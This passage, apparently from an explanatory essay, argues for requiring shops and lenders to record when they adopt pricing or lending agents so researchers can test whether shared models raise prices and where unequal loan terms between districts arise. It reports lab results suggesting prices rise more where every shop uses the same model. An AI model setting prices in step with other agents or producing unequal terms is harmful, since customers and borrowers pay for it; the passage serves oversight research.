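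Real markets are harder to study because nobody has to record when a business starts letting an agent set its prices. If shops had to record that date and the model they used, researchers could repeat the German study without guessing which businesses had adopted the software. They could also test whether, as the laboratory results suggest, prices rise more in towns where every shop uses the same model than in towns where shops use different ones.

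Most of the loan records already exist. A supervisor with data from 50 lenders and 40 brokers could check where the gap between districts appears. If one lender's borrowers get unequal terms no matter which broker they use, the cause is probably that lender or its agent, and a duty on the lender would be enough. If the gap appears only when certain lenders deal with certain brokers, no test of either agent alone would have found it.
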